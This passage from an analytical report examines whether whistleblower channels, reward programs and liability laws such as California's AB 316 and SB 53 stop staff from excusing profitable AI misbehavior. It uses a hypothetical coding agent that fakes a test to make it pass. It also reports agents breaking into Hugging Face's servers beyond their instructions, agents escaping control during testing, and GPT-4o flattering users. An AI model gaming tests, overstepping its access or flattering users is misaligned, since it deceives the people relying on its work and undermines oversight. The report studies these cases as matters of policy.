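Neither study tests whether a law against retaliation makes people speak up. Such a law mostly helps after the harm is done, because an employee has to suffer retaliation and then prove it.

### Hotlines

Many companies run a phone line or web page where staff can report misconduct, often anonymously. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them with questions about possible misconduct. At about a fifth of the companies, he ran into an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line.

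Where hotlines work, heavy use seems to be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed more than a million reports from a company that runs hotlines for over 900 public companies. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

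The likely reason is that managers can fix a problem before it reaches court. But companies that treat their staff well may get more reports and fewer lawsuits, so the study can't show that a better hotline would reduce a particular company's lawsuits. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure, because a company that persuades a whistleblower to keep quiet will have fewer of them too.

An internal report about profitable misbehavior goes to people who may also be profiting from it. The contractor's engineer would normally report to the project lead, who earned the same bonus. Even a warning that reaches executives may change nothing. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in reached executives, who reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly.

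### Rewards

The SEC began paying for tips in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. Someone whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Chicago Booth describes how a former surgeon in Brazil earned $4.5 million by reporting a kickback scheme at the local unit of Zimmer Biomet, a medical device maker. The company paid a $30 million penalty.

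Such payments are rare. In the program's first ten years, the SEC received more than 52,000 tips and paid 214 people, about one for every 240 tips. A Bloomberg investigation, which Chicago Booth also cites, found that the program often ignored its own rules and had enriched law firms that hired former SEC officials.

Rewards seem to bring employees forward. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The law is most useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others, though other differences between the industries may explain some of the gap. The 2007 draft also reports that the rewards did not increase frivolous suits.

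It is hard to study whether the SEC's program prevents fraud, rather than just exposing it, because the program applied to nearly all public companies at once. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee used companies already exposed to state false claims laws as a comparison group. When a state's pension fund owns shares in a company, accounting fraud at that company can count as fraud against the state. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws broad enough to cover this.

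Companies in which those states' funds held shares therefore already faced the risk of paid whistleblowers, while other companies first faced it in 2011. Berger and Lee compared the two groups, using the financial reports of more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. The probability of fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to those already exposed, depending on the statistical model. The state laws had earlier reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and the effect was larger where the laws offered whistleblowers more money.

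Berger and Lee's probability, however, is the F-score, which other researchers devised to estimate the risk of misstated accounts. It is based on a company's financial statements rather than a count of frauds. Its inputs include the quality of the company's accruals (income and costs recorded before cash changes hands), its performance and its use of outside financing. A manager who fears a tip might become more cautious about honest judgment calls, which could lower the score without preventing any fraud.

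Using a score made sense because a reward program should lead regulators to catch a larger share of frauds while making fraud less common, so the number of frauds caught could rise or fall. But the score cannot support very precise conclusions. Berger and Lee multiply the middle of their range, 17%, by a rough estimate that 11.2% of large public companies are committing fraud, and conclude that the program prevents fraud at about 1.9% of such companies. This assumes that a score 17% lower means 17% fewer frauds.

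Wiedman and Zhu found a similar result with a different method, described in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They measured "abnormal" accruals, the part that a company's cash flow, sales and equipment don't explain. These fell about 11% after the program began. They fell more than in Canada, which the program did not cover, and did not fall significantly among American health care companies, which already faced paid whistleblowers.

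We would expect that null result if the rewards caused the change. In a smaller sample of 224 companies, the improvement was greatest where internal reporting systems had been weak, so outside rewards may partly make up for a poor hotline. But abnormal accruals, like the F-score, are calculated from companies' financial accounts.

None of these measures would detect a faked software test, because the contractor's accounts would show a real invoice and a real payment. The studies are evidence that managers respond to the threat of a paid tip, but they don't show that this response would extend to an AI's work.

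Whistleblower rewards might help catch AI misbehavior that pays. Berger and Lee point out that even honest managers may worry about frauds they haven't heard of, and so tighten their controls to find them before a whistleblower does. An agent's cheating is this kind of problem, since it can happen without any manager ordering it or knowing about it. If somebody on the team could earn a large reward for reporting it, a manager would have more reason to find out how the agent got the tests to pass.

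Offering people money to report wrongdoing can also make them less willing to do it. *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) found this effect in some cases, using survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees. Money seemed to help most when the wrongdoing did not outrage them. Special-casing would outrage few people, so money may help there.

In the simple model of the engineer's decision, the pull toward silence was +1.2 once the engineer had a good excuse. A 10% chance of a reward worth twice the bonus would reduce it to −0.8, but American law doesn't offer the engineer that reward. The SEC pays only for violations of securities law with sanctions above $1 million. The engineer might be able to share in the money recovered if the team had faked a test for a state postal agency and knowingly billed for it, but the delivery company isn't part of the government.

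The million-dollar minimum may also encourage waiting, because someone who spots a small fraud early has less to gain by reporting it than by letting it grow. This is an inference from the rules, but such an incentive would be a serious flaw in a reward program for AI misbehavior, because the same agent can repeat a small fault in thousands of jobs.

### People who see nothing to report

All these measures depend on someone knowing about a wrong and deciding whether to report it. Rationalization interferes earlier, because morally disengaged employees are less likely to notice a moral question and people who profit from a wrong tend to judge it more leniently. An engineer who has come to see the special case as a workaround won't report it to a fraud hotline, however effective and safe the hotline is.

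A reward has some advantage here over protection from retaliation, which helps only people who already want to report. A reward can motivate even an engineer who doesn't object to the misbehavior, as long as the engineer realizes that a regulator would.

Shared excuses also make a large team less of a safeguard than it seems. Suppose four people know about the faked test and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If they have all adopted the same excuse, they will tend to report together or not at all, and the chance falls toward 20%. A fifth colleague who hears the same excuse would barely change that, but an outsider with a 50% chance of reporting would raise it to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

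These numbers are invented, but they suggest why channels depend so heavily on people who don't share the gain. For the refund program, such people might include a programmer who joins after the bonuses, a former employee, an outside tester or someone who answers complaints at the delivery company. The Brazilian surgeon was not an employee of Zimmer Biomet when he sent his tip, and university researchers, who did not sell cars, measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road.

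Insiders do sometimes report misconduct that their company profits from. One Volkswagen employee ignored the script and told California's regulator about the software. But this was 17 months after Volkswagen had learned of the university's tests, and the regulator was already asking questions.

Delay makes speaking up harder. An engineer who reports an AI's misbehavior right away only has to reveal what the AI did. A month later, the same report would also reveal that the engineer had known for a month, and that anyone the engineer had told knew too. A channel that offers protection from an employer may not protect people from the consequences of having stayed silent, so it is most useful in the first few days, before they get used to excusing their silence.

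### A flawed AI tool at Veterans Affairs

A technologist at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who had no stake in an AI tool reported that it didn't work. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes his case. He joined the VA in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a temporary government appointment, to shorten the time veterans wait for decisions on disability benefits.

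The VA had an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labor costs. The fellow found that it made wrong predictions and told his supervisor in March 2021. A larger analysis of 716,000 claims showed that the tool slowed claims by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks.

He published a blog post about the problems in April, with the VA's approval. The agency then repackaged the tool without changing the model inside it and put it back into use. He took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May. In July the VA withdrew the tool because it "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending his contract. The VA removed him on July 7, although his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

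The tool was an inaccurate program whose reported savings made a project look good. As far as the case reveals, it did not deceive anyone by itself. The fellow was fairly well placed to say it was inaccurate, because the VA had hired him to shorten the wait, and he gained nothing if the tool only appeared to do that.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, dismissed his whistleblower case without deciding whether the VA had retaliated. On September 22, 2026, more than five years after he lost his position, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal. It held that he had made detailed and well-supported allegations of gross mismanagement, so his appeal can go ahead. A concurring opinion warned against discouraging experiments that might reduce the backlog of claims, but said the VA appeared to have been unresponsive to reasonable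 attempts to raise concerns.

The court has not found that the VA punished him for speaking up, and the agency may yet show that it had other reasons. The VA withdrew the tool four months after his first warning, so the case doesn't show that the channels failed completely. But a colleague would mainly have learned that the person who was right about the AI had to leave.

The VA itself may have trouble saying how often whistleblowers get their jobs or leave restored. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department can't consistently track the corrective actions it takes in whistleblower cases. Officials said their data systems weren't designed to do that.

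### Would the law protect the engineer?

The VA fellow had one legal advantage, because federal employees can get protection for reporting gross mismanagement even if nobody meant to break a law. Someone at a private company usually needs to point to a violation or a serious danger to be protected. The table shows how several rules and proposals would apply to an engineer who reports the faked refund test.

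| Rule | Status | What the report must concern | Does it cover the refund test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | A violation of law | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes that the team is defrauding the client |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A breach of SB 53 or, for some staff, a catastrophic risk | No |
| EU whistleblower rules | In force, and covering the AI Act since August 2026 | A breach of EU law in certain areas | Perhaps, if wrong refunds break consumer law |
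| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | A violation of federal law or a serious public danger, connected with AI | Perhaps, if the silence amounts to fraud |
| Bill on companies the Federal Trade Commission oversees | Proposed | Wrongdoing at such a company | Perhaps |

California passed SB 53 in September 2025 to make developers of the most powerful AI models more open about the models' risks. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed that threshold. The refund contractor only uses a model, so it has no duties under SB 53 and the engineer has no violation of that law to report.

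The threshold for harm would also rule out the refund test. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The danger must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model acting without meaningful human supervision and doing something that would be theft if a person did it, including theft by false pretense. Collecting payment for a program that only appears to work is arguably close to that. But if each wrong refund cost a customer $10, the agent would have to make more than 100 million of them to pass the damage threshold.

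LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify either, whereas New York protects people who report a significant danger to even one person. The threshold suits a law about catastrophes, but it leaves out most of the ordinary, profitable cheating that staff find easiest to excuse.

SB 53 does more for staff at the developers themselves. All their employees can get protection for reporting that the company has broken SB 53, for example by making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, ignoring its own published safety framework or failing to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A smaller group of "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents can also get protection for reporting a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken.

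LawAI says a court could read the definition of this smaller group to cover either anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. Safety staff may be less tempted than others to excuse a model that passes its tests by cheating, because their job is to find such problems. But they often own shares in the company, so they can still gain from its success.

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire them to test models and they are among the people least likely to share in a product's profits. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to count them as an employee.

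Large frontier developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform the board every quarter, so one manager can't easily ignore it. Covered employees can use the channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe in the violation or danger. An employee who raises an honest but poorly founded concern may therefore have no legal claim if the company discovers who they are and retaliates.

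The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The threat of a lawsuit by the employee may deter retaliation more, since the employee can seek damages and a court order, and SB 53 can shift the burden of proof to the employer.

California's older labor law would help the contractor's engineer more than SB 53 would. It protects employees who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate about something they reasonably believe is illegal. But fraud usually requires intent, and nobody on the team intended to deceive the client on the night the agent faked the test. There may be no violation to report until someone finds out and lets the client go on believing that the program works. The fact staff use as an excuse, that nobody told the agent to do it, therefore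 also weakens the engineer's legal protection when speaking up would be easiest.

The law's list of protected recipients also leaves out the client. An engineer who tells the project lead has used a protected channel, but calling the delivery company may not be protected, even though the company could stop the wrong refunds.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, suppliers, former staff and, as LawAI notes, family members. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But the AI Act doesn't treat calculating refunds for late parcels as a high-risk use, so a faked test would probably not breach the Act. The directive also covers consumer protection, so the engineer's best argument would be that customers are losing refunds they have a right to.

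In the United States, federal protection for AI staff is still a proposal. Senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and a report would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths to qualify. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, published in August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urge Congress to expand the proposals still before it. They argue that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, and so fail AI staff who are worried about things that aren't illegal yet.

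A bill that isn't specifically about AI might suit the refund case better. On October 9, 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced legislation to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission polices deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve a frontier model. How much the bill would help the engineer depends on whether the commission treats the faked test as deception.

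### What companies let their staff say

Contracts can discourage people from speaking up even when the law would protect them. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns later that year.

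Thirteen signatures are weak evidence of what thousands of other employees thought. People who sign such letters are also unusual, almost by definition, because they have decided to speak.

Disputes over dismissals are harder to judge than contracts. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a signal to everyone still at the company, and it probably does discourage some people from raising concerns, even if OpenAI's account is true.

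At Google DeepMind, the dispute in November 2026 was about a lifetime non-disparagement clause. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned on October 20 and then publicly criticized the company despite the clause. She had expected that her activism might get her fired, but said that "being sued by Google is different".

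Her complaint is about Google's customers rather than AI misbehavior. She objects to Google's cloud contract with Israel, which she says makes the company complicit in genocide in Gaza, and to its agreement to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Google has said that its work with Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". More than 600 employees had signed a petition against the Pentagon deal before Google announced it.

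Liguori first tried to persuade her colleagues. She sent her team a letter and asked to discuss the Israeli contract at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also posted news articles in internal channels, but she says those containing the word "genocide" were removed for violating a policy on aggressive language. A company may reasonably want to keep political arguments out of its work channels, but the restrictions left her with only public criticism, which her contract forbade.

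In the first week of November, a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize Google after leaving. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) describes Liguori as inspiring other employees to fight the clause. The promise removes a real threat for people who leave, but it does less for a current employee who has noticed a profitable fault in a model.

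British law voids contract terms that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime to a regulator. But an engineer reading a lifetime gag clause may not know that, and may not want to test the clause in a dispute with one of the world's most valuable companies.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London will soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. Its organizers want the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would help armed forces automate killing. A union could also give staff someone to consult who doesn't report to their manager. But its members would still own shares and receive bonuses, so they might make the same excuses as the company for a less visible problem, such as an inflated test score.

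## Do liability rules stop people from blaming the machine?

Unlike whistleblower channels, liability rules don't depend on somebody at the company objecting, because a court can order the company to pay even if everyone who works there has a comfortable excuse. California has also banned one such excuse. Since January 1, 2026, defendants in civil lawsuits there over harm done by an AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

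### California's ban

The ban, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers everyone from the company that trained the model to the business that deploys it. As the law firm Baker Botts notes in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, an operator can't use the argument even if it knew little about how the model worked. If the delivery company sued in California, the contractor could not defend itself by saying that the agent had faked the refund test on its own.

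Legislators were mostly acting pre-emptively. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports no case in which a defendant had won by blaming the machine. Its one example of an attempt is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterward. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

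Supporters wanted to settle the question before companies could spend years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from one of the bill's sponsors, points out that an AI has no insurance or bank account, so nobody could collect damages from it. It also compares AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't blame the dog.

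Opponents thought the bill was premature or too broad. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill limited defendants' arguments before anyone had decided when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet, a network of technology executives, feared that companies would become liable for any harm associated with AI, however careful they had been. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also worried that a court might exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved.

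The Senate dealt with that last worry by adding a clause that preserves other defenses, and the Assembly then passed the bill by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). In the refund case, the contractor could still make three arguments:

- **Causation.** The refunds were wrong for another reason, such as bad data from the delivery company.
- **Foreseeability.** No reasonable team would have expected the agent to fake a test.
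- **Other people's fault.** The vendor sold an agent that it knew would cheat, or the client skipped checks it should have made.

The argument about foreseeability is close to the one California banned. "The agent did it by itself" and "nobody could have known the agent would do it" are different legal claims, but the same engineer could easily make both. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of the bill, adds to the confusion by saying that the bill "seeks to foreclose" the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, although the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how to separate the two claims. Every new study of agents that cheat on tests makes it harder for a software company to say that it could not have expected such behavior.

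No study has yet measured whether AB 316 changes how staff behave. It may have little direct effect, because it limits only what defendants can argue in court, and engineers can still privately blame the machine. It could still matter indirectly if companies expect to lose more lawsuits and so check their agents' work more carefully. Researchers could test the direct effect by giving engineers a profitable faked result and telling only half of them about the law.

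### What companies argue instead

No published ruling seems to have depended on AB 316 in its first eleven months. Companies accused of causing harm with AI have mostly used defenses that the law still allows. When the family of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company disputed causation, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is using a foreseeability defense in a case about a mass shooting in Florida, where AB 316 doesn't apply. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

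The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the kind of case legislators had in mind. According to KQED, OpenAI's models were told to hack but not to break into another company's servers, so the claim that they acted on their own would be partly true. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

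Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX a few days earlier. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) stresses that the companies' agents acted "without human control" and that the companies know they cannot reliably control them. Plaintiffs are now basing accusations on the autonomy that once looked like a possible defense.

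### When the law rewards not looking

Whether a company or its staff gain anything by staying ignorant depends on what the other side has to prove. Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for the harm however careful they were. California holds dog owners strictly liable for most bites, but AB 316 does not impose strict liability on anyone, so the sponsors' comparison to dog owners is a little misleading.

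Negligence requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable harm. The Assembly's analysis gives the example of a company that never properly tests how its navigation software handles construction zones. If the software speeds up at a road closure and injures a pedestrian, the company is liable because a careful company would have tested for that. Other claims, such as fraud, usually require proof that the defendant knew the truth or intended to deceive.

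| Basis of liability | What the injured party must prove | Position of a lead who never opened the file |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A defect caused the harm | No better than if the lead had opened it |
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care caused foreseeable harm | Worse, if a careful lead would have opened it |
| Knowledge or intent | The defendant knew about the wrong or meant it | Often better |

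The last rule rewards ignorance. Suppose the project lead owns the contracting company, and so would pay any penalty, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the overnight pass is fake. The payment is worth 10, and an honest lead who finds a fake will lose it. Opening the file therefore costs an honest lead 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. If the law punishes only people who knew, a lead who leaves the file closed avoids both that cost and any penalty.

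Strict liability removes this protection, but it may not make the lead look if the rule is rarely enforced. Suppose the penalty is 40 and the client has a 10% chance of discovering the fake. Leaving the file closed then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.2, which is less than the cost of 3 for looking. Looking has the lower expected cost only if the chance of discovery is above 25%.

Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, bases liability on intent. Baker Botts contrasts the act's emphasis on intentional misconduct with liability based on impact. The act prohibits, for example, deploying an AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. It would not apply to the refund team, because nobody wanted the team's agent to fake a test. The client could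 still sue in Texas for breach of contract, where intent usually doesn't matter.

The European Union is moving toward strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link if it seems likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help customers who got the wrong refund.

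American courts partly address deliberate ignorance by treating willful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that people are willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

The lead on the refund project has done nothing so elaborate. Much of the ignorance in the experiments on moral wiggle room also came from inertia, so a test that requires "deliberate actions" may miss the most common way people stay ignorant. Some laws are broader, such as the False Claims Act, which counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. It could more easily cover a lead who bills a federal agency for a suspicious result without looking into it.

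AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but removing that defense doesn't prove that anyone intended what the AI did. The Assembly's privacy committee asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, apply when an AI causes the harm, and left the question open.

### Does the threat of liability change conduct?

The broadest evidence comes from research on deterring corporate crime. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Single measures generally had weak or inconsistent effects. Combinations deterred both individuals and companies most consistently, and regular inspections looked promising when regulators also educated the industry or cooperated with it. Few of the studies were rigorous experiments, so these conclusions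 are tentative.

On this evidence, we shouldn't expect much from AB 316 by itself. It is a single law with no inspections, and it matters only if someone who was harmed finds out and sues. It might do more if combined with checks that raise the chance of discovery.

Personal liability seems to affect people more reliably, at least when their own savings are at risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws on married couples' property protected part of a family's wealth from the husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. So otherwise similar bankers had more or less to lose depending on when they married. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that followed.

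This is unusually good evidence, because few bankers are likely to have chosen when to marry based on lending rules. But those bankers could lose their homes over their own decisions, whereas an engineer who keeps quiet about a coding agent's misbehavior will rarely be sued personally, since plaintiffs prefer defendants who can pay.

Another approach is to make a named person vouch for the result. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts and the controls behind them, partly to counter the excuse that the boss didn't know. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act, but did more to change their reported profits through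 real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

Their study compares the years before and after the law, but the scandals had also frightened executives and auditors, so certification may not have caused the shift. The shift is still a reason to worry that a contractor who has to sign that no test was special-cased might stop accepting that trick and start accepting another that the form doesn't mention.

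Clawbacks, rules that let a company take back pay, have produced similarly mixed results. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that companies corrected their published accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. The companies may have made fewer errors, but a correction also triggers a clawback, so executives have a new reason to resist correcting the accounts.

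In an experiment reported in *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, Pyzoha (2015) asked financial executives how they would respond if an auditor proposed correcting the accounts. When a clawback applied, executives whose pay depended more on results were less willing to agree, though a stronger auditor reduced their reluctance. The case was hypothetical, but the result is a good reason not to treat a fall in admitted errors as proof of better conduct.

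### Who pays, and who gained

Most liability for an AI's misbehavior falls on companies. If the delivery company wins its lawsuit, the contractor's owners pay, while the engineer and the lead may not have to return bonuses they have already spent. A penalty on the company affects what the engineer stands to lose, S in the simple model of the engineer's decision, only if the company passes some of it on, for example by firing someone. Companies can also pass the cost to each other. Baker Botts advises companies that use another company's AI to review who must pay for claims under their contracts. An operator whose vendor will pay has less reason to look into what the AI did.

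Some plaintiffs do sue individuals. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The plaintiff says GPT-4o reinforced his delusions before he attempted suicide. The complaint pleads strict liability and negligence, and alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team to rush the model out. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to people in the state. Such lawsuits might make chief executives more cautious, but they barely affect employees several levels below them.

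A clawback on the team's bonuses would take money back from the people who gained. With the earlier invented numbers, the engineer's net pull toward silence was 10 − 4 − 4.8 = +1.2. If discovery also means returning the bonus of 10, the expected loss rises from 0.1 × 40 to 0.1 × 50, and the pull falls to +0.2. The engineer still keeps quiet, but would now speak up if the chance of being held responsible exceeded 10.4%, rather than 13%.

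The main American clawback rules cover only executives of companies listed on stock exchanges, and apply only when those companies correct their accounts. A contractor could write its own rule, under which the team loses its bonus if anyone finds a faked test within a year. The rule would need an exception for people who report the fake themselves, because otherwise an engineer would lose the same bonus by speaking up as by getting caught.

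### Will harsher rules make people hide more?

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made a general version of this objection in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that is liable for its employees' crimes regardless of its precautions has a reason to prevent them, but investigating may produce the evidence that convicts it. If that risk outweighs the benefit of preventing crimes, a harsher penalty makes the company investigate less. An AI developer that keeps detailed logs of its agents' behavior faces the same problem.

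Recent lawsuits give developers grounds for this fear. OpenAI published a fairly candid account of how GPT-4o came to flatter its users, and the Lines complaint quotes the company's admission that the model's responses were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The nonprofits' complaint quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lawyer who reads these complaints might well advise a client to publish less.

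*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state attorney general's complaint accuses OpenAI of holding back by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is true, fear of liability may be part of the reason, though companies also resist subpoenas to protect trade secrets or because the requests are too broad. The deletion of files at Volkswagen is still the clearest example of concealment out of fear of the law.

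However, the threat of enforcement can also make companies more open, and it seems to work better when they are also offered immunity. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied a program in which the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they received immunity for what they disclosed.

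When discovery is unlikely, the penalty for companies that confess has to be much lower than the penalty for those that get caught. If a company has a 10% chance of getting caught and would then pay 40, silence costs it 4 on average. Halving the penalty to 20 for those who confess would still make confessing cost five times as much as silence. The discount would have to exceed 90% to make confessing cheaper. If the chance of discovery doubled, a discount of just over 80% would be enough. Texas's act in effect offers a full discount for some violations by giving a defense to companies that discover the problem through their own testing.

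The risk of concealment is therefore a good reason not to rely on higher penalties alone, but a weaker objection to rules that make discovery more likely and treat people better if they speak up early. AB 316 does neither, but it adds little reason to conceal anything, because the argument it removes was unlikely to succeed.

### Small fines and outside auditors

Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will add its own penalties for frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

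A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so the same fine would be less than 0.01% of its revenue, or about 40 minutes' worth. If reporting an incident late let a developer keep a profitable model on sale for one extra day, the developer would gain far more than it risked in fines. The fine may still matter if it leads to bad publicity, private lawsuits or questions from investors.

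Courts can impose much larger penalties, but even these can be small for the biggest companies. In March 2026, a New Mexico case ended with $375 million in civil penalties against Meta for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, so the company takes in $375 million in under 17 hours. A day after the New Mexico case ended, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design.

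Illinois is trying to make discovery more likely instead. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). By September, California's governor had also signed bills relating to independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

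An audit could weaken two excuses. If a developer's staff know that an outsider will ask about dismissed warnings, the developer has more reason to investigate them, and nobody who reads the auditor's report can claim not to have known about the problems it records. Neither effect would reach the refund contractor, which uses a model but doesn't develop one. Auditors also miss a great deal, as they did in Dyck and colleagues' study of corporate fraud, and someone auditing AI use who checks whether a company has a procedure may never see what an agent did overnight.

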